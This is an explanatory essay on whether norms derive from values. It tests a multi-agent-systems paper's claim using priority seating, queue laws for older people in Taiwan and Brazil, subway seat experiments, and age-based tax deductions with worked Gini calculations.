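# Whether norms and values can be derived from one another, and why they may conflict

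## Norms, values and the argument for modelling them separately

Norms and values are both standards that communities use to guide and judge what people do. A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits conduct, whether it is written in a statute or exists only as a shared expectation. A value is something that a person or community considers worth promoting or respecting, such as equality or health. People mix the two in everyday talk when they defend a rule by naming the value behind it, or guess at another community's values from its rules. Philosophers have long argued about how closely norms and values are connected. Computer scientists face the same problem when they build simulated societies, because they have to decide whether to model norms and values together or separately.

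A community can prize equality and still send older people to the front of the queue or exempt them from a tax. Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2022), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, took such cases to show that norms and values may be incompatible, and concluded that "they should be considered independently". They study normative multi-agent systems, which are programs in which many software agents interact under shared rules, but anyone can check the example against ordinary life. The interpretation of the example depends on what the reader means by "equality" and "derive", since both words have several meanings.

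### How norms and values differ

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, base their whole framework on the contrast between norms, which are either met or violated, and values, which can be promoted or undermined to different degrees. Given the relevant facts, a driver either complied with the rule to stop at a red light or violated it, while a society can be somewhat equal, or more equal than it was ten years ago. The degrees need not be numbers, since sometimes we can only say that one outcome does better than another on a particular value. In their formal sketch, norms mark out a region of acceptable actions, and an agent picks the action in that region that scores highest on the value. They warn against confusing this contrast with the one between procedures and results, since a norm can require a particular result and people can value a procedure for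 its own sake.

Philosophers draw much the same line between "deontic" notions (required, permitted, forbidden) and "evaluative" ones (good, bad, better). In *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, Tappolet points out that one action can be braver than another, but no action is a bit obligatory. One could object that killing is more forbidden than lying, since someone forced to choose between them ought to lie. Tappolet answers that one duty can take priority over another without either of them coming in degrees.

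Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, adds some less obvious differences. An act is required exactly when not doing it is not permitted, so "required" and "permitted" can each be defined in terms of the other. "Good" has no such counterpart, because it can be good to do something and also good not to do it. There is a neutral point between good and bad, but nothing comparable between required and forbidden. Alternatives also affect whether an act is required differently from how they affect its goodness. If a clinic has one antidote, the doctor must give it. If the clinic also has a second, equally effective antidote, giving the first becomes optional, though it would do the patient just as much good.

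According to Habermas (1998), duties are strict and values are less binding, so what is morally right differs from what is worth striving for.

These differences give a programmer some reason to store norms and values separately, even if the two never conflict. A yes-or-no condition is a different sort of object from a quantity to increase. Sileno and Zurek concede that one can often rewrite the condition as a quantity, for instance by telling a program to minimise violations, but they doubt that the two versions work equally well in practice. None of this shows that norms have a source other than values.

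A claim about what people value differs from a claim about what is good. "This community values equality" describes the community, and it could be true even if equality were not good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* sorts claims about goodness into several types, including "pleasure is good", "it is good that you came" and "she is good for him". None of these describes what a group values. Riad and colleagues discuss values that people hold, which they call motivational values and treat as preferred states or ways of behaving. Their example therefore can't settle whether duty ultimately rests on goodness or goodness on duty, which philosophers debate on other grounds.

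### The argument in steps

Riad and colleagues state their case in a few sentences. Written out in full, with the missing steps supplied, it runs roughly like this:

1. A community can hold equality as a value.
2. The same community can have a norm that gives older people priority in queues, or one that exempts them from tax.
3. Such norms are incompatible with equality, in the sense that following them sets equality back or violates it.
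4. If a community derived its norms from its values, the norms would not be incompatible with those values.
5. So communities do not derive all their norms from their values.
6. So a model should represent norms and values separately, with neither defined by the other.

The opening premises and the conclusion are theirs. Steps 4 and 5 are a reconstruction, but the argument needs something like them, because a clash between a rule and a value doesn't show where the rule came from unless derived rules never clash with values.

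The paper also mentions older people in a separate example, in which passengers leave the front seats of a bus to them so that they can be close to the doors. Riad and colleagues use this example, along with the rule that traffic gives way to emergency vehicles, only to illustrate what a norm is. They add that such a norm might be obligatory in one society and merely recommended or allowed in another. They do not say that the bus norm conflicts with equality. If anything, the example suggests that a norm and a value agree, since the norm has a purpose and so probably has some value behind it.

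They use parental leave to illustrate the difference between a norm and a value. Companies give maternity leave as a norm, and a company that values equality between men and women can give both the same leave. The value changes the norm here, so the example does not show that the two are independent.

Riad and colleagues criticise earlier systems that built norms out of values. By their account, Nahian and colleagues trained classifiers on a children's educational comic strip, so that the program would learn values from the main character and then classify situations as normative or non-normative. Noothigattu and colleagues defined ethical values as norms and had a Pac-Man agent learn them from expert demonstrations. Heidari and colleagues created norms to promote particular values and linked the two in a fixed "value tree". Riad and colleagues argue that in each case the designers assumed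 a link between norms and values that real societies often lack.

The habit of merging norms and values persists. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, describes values as "the foundational norms for social interactions". That vocabulary makes the queue example awkward to state, because a value of equality and a rule of priority both become norms, one merely more foundational than the other. This is a decent argument for using two words and giving each its own entry in a model, but it doesn't show that norms don't come from values.

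### Four senses of "derive"

The argument now depends on the fourth step, that derived norms would never clash with the values they came from. Whether that is true depends on what derivation is.

The first sense of "derive" is logical entailment, where the statement of the value alone yields the norm. Hardly any norm follows from a value in this sense. "Equality is worth promoting" does not mention queues, and even if it did, it would not pick out a rule for them, since serving people in order of arrival and drawing lots both treat everyone alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) makes the same point about the basic idea that all people have equal moral worth. No particular conception of just equality can be deduced from that idea, and the rival conceptions are different interpretations of it. So if "derive" means "entail", norms are independent of values even where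 the two agree perfectly, and the conflict over older people has no bearing on the question.

A definition would make a stronger link. On this reading, to call something a norm just is to say that it serves the value. Berker is helpful here because he separates claims that people tend to blur, using the theory that we must always do whatever has the best results:

- Required acts and acts with the best results might always coincide, which proves little on its own ("biconditionals are cheap", he writes).
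- An act might be required *because* it has the best results, in which case duty depends on goodness but remains a different thing.
- Being required and having the best results might be one and the same property, or the two phrases might have the same meaning.

Only the last of these comes close to defining norms by values, and Berker finds it implausibly strong. It looks hopeless for the norms of an actual community. A queue rule exists because people expect one another to follow it, whether or not it promotes equality. A single existing norm that sets equality back is enough to refute a definition of norms as whatever serves equality, but not a definition in terms of the community's values taken together.

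A norm can also derive from a value historically, when people adopt the norm because they already hold the value. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, assume something like this. Each society adopts a finite set of basic values, ranks them, and designs norms to foster behaviour in line with them. Sileno and Zurek suggest that the order may be reversed for a person entering a community. Norms are easier to follow than values are to weigh, so the newcomer learns the norms first and the values later, as an explanation. A child can learn to give up a seat years before having any idea of respect for age. In either case, the norm may fail to serve the value. Suppose a country exempted pensioners from a tax to make incomes more equal when most pensioners were poor, and kept the exemption after they had become richer than average. The exemption would then make incomes less equal.

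Finally, a community or a programmer can select a norm as the best available means to a value. Sierra and colleagues formalise this by representing an agent's preference between any two states of the world, with respect to each value, as a number from −1 to 1. A norm changes the outcomes of actions. For example, a 20 per cent income tax means that payday raises a worker's money by 80 per cent of the salary instead of all of it. The norm's alignment with a value is the average preference over all the steps in the possible paths through the changed world. The norm promotes the value if this average is positive and sets it back if the average is negative.

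When a community holds more than one value, the best norm overall can easily be bad for one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a priority rule for older people scores −0.2 on equality and 0.6 on care for the frail, while strict order of arrival scores 0.2 and −0.1. If we take a plain average across values, a method that Sierra and colleagues offer, the priority rule wins by 0.2 to 0.05. The community has then chosen its norm entirely by its values, yet the norm is incompatible with equality. Riad and colleagues cannot consistently reject this sense of derivation, because their own model chooses the settings of its norms by how well they serve a list of values.

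So the fourth step fails for origin and selection, which are probably what most people mean when they say a rule comes from a value.

Deriving a value from a norm is also difficult, because the same rule can express different values. A rule that sends older people to the front of a queue might express respect for age, concern for people who find standing painful, or a wish to reward decades of work. A tax exemption for older people might also reflect a government's interest in their votes. To identify the value, an observer needs more information, such as how people defend the rule and when they make exceptions to it.

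### Three kinds of conflict

"Incompatible" covers several situations too, and they differ in how much trouble they cause.

The most serious problem is contradiction. Tappolet gives the example of drowning twins who are too far apart for anyone to save both. It seems that the rescuer ought to save the first and ought to save the second. If someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, then the rescuer ought to save both. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that the rescuer can save both, which is false. Values don't generate this problem. Tappolet observes that it may be desirable to marry Pierre and desirable to marry Paul without being at all desirable to marry both. In Sileno and Zurek's terms, a conflict of norms remains unresolved when the acceptable region is empty, so that every available action breaks some rule. A receptionist would face such a conflict under two unranked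 rules, one to serve older patients first and one to serve everybody in order of arrival. If she had only the priority rule and a high regard for equality, she could still follow the rule, though she might regret doing so.

Her regret would be a response to a milder conflict, in which following the norm makes a value less fully realised. This is negative alignment as Sierra and colleagues define it, and it comes in degrees. A community can live with it indefinitely. It involves no logical contradiction, just as there is none when someone who values health eats cake.

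The norm may also stand in for a second value. If people keep the priority rule because they care about the frail, the real conflict is between care and equality, and the norm only makes it visible. Riad and colleagues accept that values can conflict, and give fairness and equality as a possible example. But then a norm can come from one value and be incompatible with another, which their argument has to rule out. They could claim only that the priority rule does not come from *equality*. That is very plausible on some readings of the word, but it is a modest result, and it leaves open that every norm in the community comes from some value.

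One rough test for telling a mere setback from a clash of values is to imagine that the supporting reason disappears. If people would give up the rule on learning that older customers did not mind standing, concern for frailty probably supported it. If they would keep it anyway, another value, such as respect, may support it, or it may be only a habit.

### Equality of what kind?

That leaves the third premise, that priority and exemption are incompatible with equality. The oldest principle of equality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, is to treat like cases alike. This principle can't settle whether they are incompatible, because a rule that sends everyone over seventy to the front treats all people over seventy alike and all younger people alike. The dispute is about whether age ought to count as a difference, and people who say they value equality disagree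 on that.

Some people mean equal treatment, with the same rule for everyone regardless of age or other traits. Both norms break that rule, so the third premise is correct in this sense. However, the encyclopedia entry discusses whether equality should hold over complete lives or within each segment of a life. People who live long enough wait behind their elders when young and go ahead of their juniors when old, so over complete lives the people who lose out are mainly those who die early.

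Others mean equality of outcome, a small difference in what people end up with. Suppose a worker has 40 and a pensioner has 20, the tax is 25 per cent, and we ignore what the government does with the money. If both pay, they keep 30 and 15. If only the worker pays, they have 30 and 20, so the exemption narrows the gap from 15 to 10. If the pensioner has 60 instead, they keep 30 and 45 when both pay, and 30 and 60 when the pensioner is exempt, so the exemption widens the gap from 15 to 30. Whether the norm is incompatible with this kind of equality therefore depends on whether workers or pensioners are richer. Riad and colleagues measure equality in their own simulation by how evenly wealth is spread, which is a little odd, since exempting poor pensioners would increase equality on that measure.

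A queue is harder to score by outcome, because the result depends on what is measured. Giving old people priority shortens their wait at the expense of the young, but it may make the two groups more equal in tiredness or pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) raises the general difficulty that some people need more than others to reach the same result, for instance because of an illness.

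That thought leads to equal concern for people with unequal needs. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people equally from treating them *as equals*, with the same concern and respect, and he thought only the second was generally required. The encyclopedia entry on equality lists need among the usual grounds for unequal shares and gives a formula for proportional shares. If two people have the relevant quality in amounts X and Y, their shares X′ and Y′ should satisfy X/Y = X′/Y′. If standing for half an hour is three times as hard on an old woman as on the young man behind her, her claim to relief is three times as strong. On this conception, the priority rule serves equality and strict order of arrival hinders it.

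However, the rule uses age as a proxy for need, meaning an easily observed trait that stands in for the one that matters. It sends a fit seventy-five-year-old to the front ahead of a thirty-year-old with a bad back. The norm serves equal concern only to the extent that age corresponds to need. The same doubt applies to a tax exemption that treats age as a sign of poverty.

So nobody can tell whether a community's norm is incompatible with its value of equality until they know what the community means by the word, and in some cases how much money its older members have. Similar trouble is likely with other values as broad as equality. For any norm that appears to collide with a value, the useful questions are these:

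- Does the norm follow from some value that the community holds, in which sense of "follow", and with what further premises?
- Could someone who knew only the norm work out the value?
- Once the meaning of the value is clear, is there still a conflict, and is it a contradiction, a setback, or a clash between two values?

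## Priority seats and queue places for older people

Giving a seat to an older passenger can be an unwritten courtesy, a posted request or part of a legal scheme backed by fines. Children learn the courtesy by watching adults, and many transport operators also put it in writing. Metro Transit's *Priority Seating*, a page for bus and train riders in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, describes seats near the front doors for people with disabilities, seniors and anyone else who needs extra stability in a moving vehicle. Other riders may use these seats when they are empty. Metro Transit expects those riders to offer their seats to people who need them, but does not require it. Transport for London's *Internationally acclaimed artist Dame Tracey Emin helps raise awareness of non-visible conditions* (2026) describes station announcements in which Emin asks passengers to give up their seats, if they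 can, to people who need them more, and to remember that some conditions don't show.

Taiwan's law on priority seats binds transport operators, not passengers. Article 53 of the Legislative Yuan's *People with Disabilities Rights Protection Act* (*身心障礙者權益保障法*, 2025) requires public transport without reserved seating to set aside at least 15 per cent of its seats, close to the doors, and to remind passengers to give them up where necessary. Until 2025 the seats were for people with disabilities and for "the old, the weak, women and children", a stock Chinese phrase for the vulnerable. In July 2025 the legislature replaced that phrase with "others with actual need" and renamed the seats from *bo'ai zuo* (roughly, "seats of universal love") to priority seats. The president promulgated the change on 1 August 2025, and the Taipei City Government's copy of the Act still had the new wording a year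 later. An older passenger who can stand comfortably therefore no longer has priority under the statute. The Taipei Times (2025) notes that refusing to give up a seat is not a crime.

Brazil has gone further with queues. Under the Presidência da República's *Lei No 10.048, de 8 de novembro de 2000* (2000), in the version in force in September 2025, public offices, companies that run public services and banks must give priority to people with disabilities, autistic people, anyone aged 60 or over, pregnant and breastfeeding women, people with small children in their arms, obese people and people with reduced mobility. Blood donors who can show a recent certificate come next. An office can meet the duty with a separate counter. If it has none, staff must serve the person right after the current customer. Transport companies must also mark reserved seats or risk a fine of 500 to 2,500 reais per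 vehicle. The Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.466, de 12 de julho de 2017* (2017) gave people over 80 priority over others aged 60 or over.

A value such as care for frail people doesn't determine how strictly to enforce a rule. Someone who holds this value might be content with a sticker or might want fines, depending largely on who would have to apply the rule. A bank clerk can check an identity card and call the next customer. On a bus, the driver is busy, so enforcement would fall to the other passengers.

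### Which values would produce the rule

None of the rules above follows from equal treatment. Care for people in need, respect for age and reciprocity across a lifetime are more plausible sources, but they lead to different rules, as these three passengers show.

| Value | Fit 70-year-old | Injured 25-year-old | Pregnant passenger, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | No priority | No priority | No priority |
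| Care for need | No priority | Priority | Usually priority |
| Respect for age | Priority | No priority | No priority |
| Reciprocity across a lifetime | Priority, after years of giving way to others | No priority until old | No priority until old |

If the rule is based on care for people in need, the seat goes to whoever would find standing hardest. A seventy-year-old who is fit enough to play tennis has no claim, while a young man with a torn ligament has a strong one. A pregnant woman usually has a strong claim too, but a woman who feels faint in her third month may need the seat more than one who feels well in her seventh. Other passengers will probably notice only the later pregnancy.

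Respect for age favours the tennis player and gives no weight to the ligament. It would also put the oldest people ahead of other older people, as Brazil does from age 80, although care could explain that rule too, because frailty becomes more common with age. Some older people do see being offered a seat as a matter of respect. In *We do not go outside, though We want to*, a study of older people's access to transport in Dhaka, interviewees complained that the young do not offer them seats on crowded buses, and a 62-year-old business owner said that everyone considers older people a burden. But respect can also be a reason not to offer a seat, because some older people would find even a respectful offer insulting. Japan Today's *The respondents feel happy to be respected as seniors in life* reports a survey of people aged 50 or over in which about 74 per cent did not use priority seats because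 they did not consider themselves old. Few people would call a fifty-year-old old, so the figure might be much lower among people of 75.

Under reciprocity, people give up seats while they are young and receive them when they are old. Taken strictly, this means a seventy-year-old visitor from a country without the custom would have no claim to a seat, though no one on the bus could tell where the visitor was from. An injured young man would also have no claim for another forty years. One could widen reciprocity into a kind of mutual insurance, where everyone helps whoever is frail and expects the same in return. The same people would then get seats as under care for need, and the two values would differ only in why those people should get them.

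No single one of these values explains the Brazilian list. Disability and pregnancy suggest need, but blood donors are, if anything, healthier than average, and their place at the end of the list looks like a reward or an incentive. gov.br's *Lei nº 10.741, de 1º de outubro de 2003* (2003), the country's statute on older people, also gives them priority for income tax refunds and speeds up their court cases, which difficulty standing can't explain. A more likely reason is that an 85-year-old who waits four years for a judgment may not live to receive it. In that case, age is a proxy for the time someone has left rather than for frailty. The reason can't be determined from the rules alone.

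Taiwan's legislators published their reasons for the change. They wanted to express social concern and mutual help, cited similar seats in Britain, South Korea and Japan, and said the new wording would fulfil the original purpose of the seats. So they treated the old list as a poor statement of a value that people already held, and rewrote the norm to fit that value. A more immediate reason was a run of confrontations between old and young passengers on the Taipei metro, after which the health ministry proposed the change, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The newspaper also reports that an official, Chang Mei-mei, said the old wording could cause misunderstandings about who should have priority. A wish for fewer fights and a concern for people in need can both lead to the same amendment.

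### Age as a proxy for need

If care for need is the main value, the many rules that mention age use it as a proxy for need, which has benefits and drawbacks. In an invented example, a carriage holds 50 passengers, ten of them over 65. Four of those ten cannot stand safely, and neither can three of the forty younger passengers. A rule that gives a seat to everyone over 65 covers four of the seven people in need, misses three, and gives six seats to people who could have stood.

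Age is a fairly weak but informative sign of need here. Forty per cent of the older passengers need a seat, against 7.5 per cent of the younger ones. Suppose there are only seven priority seats. If they go to seven people drawn at random from the whole carriage, on average about one will go to somebody who needs it (7 × 7/50 = 0.98). Drawing only from the over-65s raises the average to 2.8. With perfect knowledge of everyone's health, all seven would go to people in need.

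Passengers don't have that knowledge, so in practice a need rule gives seats to people who can make their need known. It does better than the age rule, which seats four of the seven people in need, only if at least five of them have a visible condition or are willing to speak up. A mixed rule can do better than either. Suppose one of the three younger people is on crutches, another is heavily pregnant, and the third has a heart condition that nobody can see. A rule of "over 65, or visibly in need" covers six of the seven, though it still seats six older people who could have stood. The Brazilian legislature has done something close to this by adding one group after another to its list.

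A community might reasonably want a rule that people can apply at a glance. Passengers have to decide in the few seconds after the doors close, and strangers would rather not discuss their medical histories. Metro Transit asks its riders not to question why someone needs a priority seat, which sensibly protects privacy but rules out the most obvious way of checking. A simple rule also leaves less to argue about. On a short ride, most of its mistakes do little harm, since a fit older person gets a rest and a fit younger person stands for ten minutes. The mistake is more serious when a younger passenger with a heart condition has to stand.

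Age is a less clear signal than it may seem. *Great Expectations*, a psychological study of helping, asked participants how likely they would be to offer a seat in a crowded waiting room. In the version with a "clear-cut" rule, the newcomer is an elderly woman who walks with a stick, and in the ambiguous version she is a young adult with a large parcel. The elderly woman's stick is probably a better signal than her age. In a real carriage, people must also guess whether somebody is 58 or 66, and a wrong guess can offend.

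The case for using age as a proxy for need weakens as mistakes become more harmful. The Brazilian law of 2017 extends the priority of people over 80 to health care. Lima concluded that they now come first even when their health is not at serious risk, and that the new law displaced the earlier rule on emergency queues. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the law's text, which makes an exception for emergencies. Outside emergencies, however, a man of 81 with a mild complaint goes ahead of a woman of 65 with a worse one. Few people who cared only about need would choose that rule for a clinic where a nurse could assess both patients.

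Deriving an age rule from the value of care requires further premises about how closely age tracks need, how hard need is to check, and how much harm a mistake does. These premises are factual, and the facts can change. If seventy-year-olds become healthier, care for people in need supports a higher age limit. Brazil lowered its limit from 65 to 60 in 2003, but the change came with a general statute on older people that used 60 as the threshold throughout. It may therefore reflect a wish for consistency more than any view about who finds queuing hard.

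In the queue example of Riad and colleagues, priority for older people may conflict with more than equal treatment. When the fit seventy-year-old goes ahead of the injured young man, it also conflicts with care for need, the value that most plausibly produced the norm. A norm can conflict with the value behind it simply because the people who chose the norm wanted something easy to apply.

### What passengers do

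Behaviour on trains may not be as good a guide to what people value as it seems. The best-known study began when the mother-in-law of Stanley Milgram, the psychologist famous for his experiments on obedience, complained that no one had offered her a seat on the New York subway. Milgram wondered what would have happened if she had asked. *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (Luo, 2004) describes what followed, drawing on interviews with Milgram's former students, including John Sabini, who later co-wrote the paper on the experiment.

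In the spring of 1972 ten students rode the subway in pairs and asked strangers for their seats, with one asking and the other observing. Each had 14 requests to make, spread evenly over men and women and over people above and below forty. They used four approaches:

- With a plain request and no reason, 68 per cent of 41 riders gave up their seats or moved over.
- With a written note, about 50 per cent did.
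- When the student first asked the partner, loudly and as if to a stranger, whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat, the figure was 42 per cent.
- When the student held a paperback and said it was hard to read standing up, it was 38 per cent.

Subway seats were ordinarily first come, first served, and these healthy young people had no claim to an exception. Surprisingly, riders were less willing to move when the asker gave a reason. One explanation is that riders who heard no reason assumed a serious one, such as illness, which the request to sit and read a paperback ruled out. Some of the askers did look ill. Kathryn Krogh felt so sick that she wondered afterwards whether riders had noticed and taken pity on her. Maury Silver, who tried it later, turned so pale that the man he had approached jumped up and put him in the seat. If this explanation is right, many riders were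 acting on perceived need. The groups were small, though, and nobody seems to have asked the riders why they moved. When two reporters repeated the plain request in 2004, 13 of 15 people gave up their seats, in a trial that Luo calls "far from scientific".

The students' distress is more useful here than the percentages. Milgram could not get the words out at his first attempt, and one volunteer who had promised 20 requests gave up after 14. Milgram's mother-in-law would probably have got her seat, but she might have hated asking. A rule based on need relies on people asking for seats, which these students could hardly bear to do, and people who really are ill may also have to reveal something private. One elderly rider seems to have had a clear view of who may ask whom. She told a student that it would be reasonable for her to ask for his seat if he were sitting and she were standing, but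 that she would not give him hers.

More recent observations in Taipei support the worry about asking. For *The Silent Language of Priority Seating*, Ho and Chen watched 26 episodes on the metro and then interviewed ten people. Passengers with a visible need usually got a seat, and those with an invisible one often did not. Almost everyone who wanted a seat waited passively for an offer, while more than two-thirds of those who could have given one up were absorbed in their phones. Ho and Chen suggest a discreet signal that would let people show a need without explaining it. The proportions are rough because they come from only 26 episodes, but the pattern is what we would expect if a need rule replaced an age rule and nobody changed how they asked.

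Inattention also seems to matter in Milan. In *Unexpected events and prosocial behavior*, Pagnini, Grosso and colleagues (2025) sent a woman with a false pregnant belly onto metro carriages in which every seat was taken. She stayed for one stop, two to four minutes, and someone offered her a seat on 29 of 77 rides (38 per cent). On another 61 rides, a colleague dressed as Batman also got on, through a different door about three metres away, and someone offered her a seat on 41 of them (67 per cent). None of the passengers interviewed after giving up a seat mentioned Batman as a reason, and 14 of the 32 interviewed on the Batman rides said they hadn't seen him.

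Pagnini and colleagues think that the unexpected sight of Batman broke people's routine and made them more alert, though they accept that a superhero could have reminded passengers of chivalry instead. The study was not fully randomised, but passengers in Batman's carriages are unlikely to have happened to care much more about pregnant women than passengers elsewhere in the same system. So we can't infer from the 62 per cent of ordinary rides without an offer that the people of Milan reject the norm or lack the value behind it. The reasons people gave are also hard to interpret. Of 20 interviewed passengers who gave up their seats on ordinary rides, ten talked about the importance of recognising pregnancy and six about social norms, education or safety. Some of those six may have stood up because it is expected, with no further value in mind.

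Whether people sit in unclaimed priority seats also varies from place to place. *Priority Seats on Japanese Trains* cites a pharmaceutical company's online survey, which found that 66.9 per cent of 1,949 people in Japan sometimes do. The most common reason, given by 618 people, was that they planned to move if someone needed the seat, and 501 said they would be in the way if they stood. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that priority seats in Taipei often stay empty even at peak hours, and that young-looking people with hidden conditions have faced shaming or harassment for using them. An empty seat on a full train helps nobody, so the Japanese habit is better on any of the values in the table, provided that people notice when someone needs the seat.

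The quarrels in Taipei have been about cases where age and need diverge. Hioe (2024) discusses one in which a 25-year-old woman, exhausted after a 12-hour shift, refused to give her seat to a woman of 80. In September 2025, after the new wording had come into force, a 73-year-old woman berated and hit a younger woman in a priority seat, and the younger woman kicked her. The following month Hung, a television reporter, found that disputes were still common although the new labels mentioned invisible needs. We can't tell from these cases whether the change made disputes more or less frequent. As Hioe points out, Taiwanese news gives disproportionate attention to filmed incidents of public violence.

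Open confrontation may be fairly unusual. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, found that only a minority of people in the main subway station in Athens rebuked strangers who littered or stood on the wrong side of an escalator. If passengers treat priority seats similarly, nobody will object to most breaches, and the rule will depend on the few people willing to speak up, even though anyone can easily see when someone breaks it.

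### The same priority for everyone who grows old

Defenders of age priority can reply that it treats people equally over their whole lives, whereas a rule favouring one sex or family would put some people at a permanent disadvantage.

This can work for people who reach an average old age. Suppose the rule makes everyone between 20 and 65 stand for one extra hour a year and saves everyone older three hours of standing a year. A person who lives to 80 gives 45 hours and gets 45 back. But somebody who dies at 50 has given 30 hours and received nothing, while somebody who lives to 95 gains 45 hours overall. Since richer people tend to live longer, the rule will on average transfer hours from poorer people to richer ones.

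A supporter might answer that nobody knows at 20 how long they will live, so everyone takes the same risk. That answer covers most early deaths, but not people who learn at 20 that they have a fatal illness and so know they will never get a seat in return. A few dozen hours of standing is a small loss compared with dying young, and most people would probably not abolish priority seats because of it. But these people are still an exception to the claim of equal treatment.

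Early disability is a harder case because the rule can harm people while they are alive. If priority depends only on age, a woman who loses the full use of a leg at 25 and dies at 60 spends 35 years giving way to people who are steadier on their feet. Brazil and Taiwan avoid this by giving disabled people priority at any age. But the reason for that priority is their need, not evening out benefits over a lifetime.

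Another problem with deriving the rule from the lifetime argument is that other rules pass the same test. Priority for everyone under 30 would pass it better, since more people live to be 25 than live to be 75, and strict order of arrival would also pass. Equal treatment over a whole life can show that age priority is acceptable, but explaining why older people should go first requires another value, such as care or respect.

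The exchange also depends on later generations continuing it on similar terms. In a carriage with 50 passengers and 30 seats, if ten passengers are old and all of them sit, half of the others must stand. If twenty are old, two-thirds of the others must stand. Taiwan, as Hioe notes, has a falling birth rate and is about to become a "super-aged" society, so its young people will probably give up more than their grandparents did. The law can also change. A Taiwanese woman who gave up her seat at 25 because the sign mentioned the elderly may, if she is still fit at 70, no longer have a claim to one under the statute.

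## Tax exemptions for older people

A tax exemption for older people costs the government money, which it must collect from other taxpayers, borrow or do without, whereas letting an older person go to the front of a queue makes everyone else wait a few minutes. American lawmakers seldom exempt older people from a tax entirely. More often, they let them subtract a fixed sum from their taxable income or from the taxable value of their house. The result can still come close to an exemption. *State Income Tax Subsidies for Seniors* (Davis and Byerly-Duke, 2023) reports that roughly eight in ten Americans over 75 pay no federal income tax, partly because of such rules.

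### Equal tax on equal incomes

People who study taxation usually judge its fairness by two standards. Horizontal equity, which is equal treatment applied to tax, requires people with equal incomes to pay equal tax. Vertical equity requires people with a greater ability to pay, which in practice usually means a higher income, to pay more. It is closer to equality of outcome but requires less, because a flat tax of 20 per cent satisfies it by taking more from the rich, yet leaves incomes as unequal as before.

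An age exemption breaks horizontal equity whenever an older and a younger person have the same income. The US budget office in effect accepts this, since OMB's *Additional deduction for the elderly* lists the long-standing extra deduction for people 65 and over as a departure from the baseline tax system. A defender could reply that the two people are not in the same position, because a woman of 75 probably has higher medical bills than a woman of 35 and less chance of a pay rise. But the younger woman may be paying for childcare. If medical bills are the relevant difference, the obvious remedy is to make them deductible at any age, as American law already does for large ones.

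Some theories of justice give no weight in itself to horizontal equity, the principle that people with the same income should pay the same tax. In *A Defense of Horizontal and Vertical Equity in Taxation*, Lindsay mentions the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who thinks tax law should maximise total welfare, and followers of John Rawls, who would set taxes so that the worst-off do as well as possible. Lindsay defends horizontal and vertical equity as compromise principles for people who disagree about whether redistribution is just. If that is right, horizontal equity resembles a norm more than a value, because people with different values can all accept it as a way of dividing the tax burden. An age exemption then looks like one group's departure from the agreed terms.

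### The Gini index and four taxpayers

As with the worker and the pensioner earlier, an age exemption can narrow or widen the gaps between incomes, depending on who is poor. The usual measure of such gaps across a whole population is the Gini index. To calculate it, take the average gap in income between two people drawn at random, counting the cases where the same person comes up twice, and divide by twice the average income. In symbols, for n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ and average income x̄,

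G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The index is 0 when everyone has the same income, and close to 1 when one person in a large population has all the income.

Suppose four people earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 and pay a flat tax of 20 per cent, which leaves them with 8, 16, 24 and 32. The gaps between the six pairs are 8, 16, 24, 8, 16 and 8, which add up to 80. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 160. The average income after tax is 20, so the index is 160 / (2 × 16 × 20) = 0.25. Now suppose two of the four are old and the government exempts them from the tax.

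| Who is old and exempt | Incomes after tax | Tax raised | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8, 16, 24, 32 | 20 | 0.25 |
| The two poorest | 10, 20, 24, 32 | 14 | 0.20 |
| The poorest and the richest | 10, 16, 24, 40 | 10 | 0.27 |
| The two richest | 8, 16, 30, 40 | 6 | 0.29 |

The rule has the same wording in every case, but whether it makes incomes more or less equal depends on the population, so nobody can work that out from the rule or the value alone. The effect is larger if the government still has to raise 20. If the two poorest are exempt, the others must pay about 29 per cent and the index falls to 0.18, whereas if the two richest are exempt, the others must pay 67 per cent and the index rises to 0.42.

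This matters for the original example because Riad and colleagues describe equality as treating all citizens equally, without bias towards any group, but calculate it as 1 − 2G. By this formula, the flat tax scores 0.50, while an exemption for older people scores 0.59 if the older people are the two poorest and 0.41 if they are the two richest. The incompatibility that Riad and colleagues assume therefore follows from their verbal description of equality, but not from their formula.

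Exempting only the person who earns 30 leaves incomes of 8, 16, 30 and 32, and the index stays at exactly 0.25. In a large population, a small gain lowers the index if it goes to someone less than (1 + G)/2 of the way up the income ranking, where G is the index, and raises it if it goes to someone above that point. With an index of 0.4, that point is the 70th percentile, so a tax cut for people a little above the middle still counts as a move towards equality.

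### The American deduction of 2025

In July 2025 Congress created a new deduction for people aged 65 and over, in the law its supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Social Security Benefits and the Senior Deduction in P.L. 119-21* (2025), each eligible person can subtract up to $6,000 from taxable income in the tax years 2025 to 2028. The deduction shrinks by 6 per cent of any income above $75,000 for a single person or $150,000 for a couple. A single person with an income of $100,000 can therefore deduct $4,500, and one with $175,000 can deduct nothing. The new deduction is in addition to the older age deduction, which is $2,000 for a single person in 2025.

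The age deductions breach horizontal equity. Suppose two single people each earn $62,810, the average for working Americans aged 65 and over, and neither receives Social Security, the public pension. A 64-year-old takes the ordinary deduction of $15,750 and pays tax on $47,060. A 65-year-old also takes the two age deductions and pays tax on $39,060. The difference is taxed at 12 per cent, so the older worker pays $960 less, $720 of which comes from the new deduction.

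A tax deduction for older people helps only those who owe tax, and it saves more for those who pay a higher rate. In examples from the Congressional Research Service, a single person who lives on the average Social Security benefit has no taxable income even without the deduction, and so gains nothing. Someone with the same benefit and another $28,150 in income saves $720. The advocacy group AARP calculates that people who pay the 22 per cent rate can save up to $1,320, as CBS News reported in *How the new $6,000 senior tax deduction could affect millions*.

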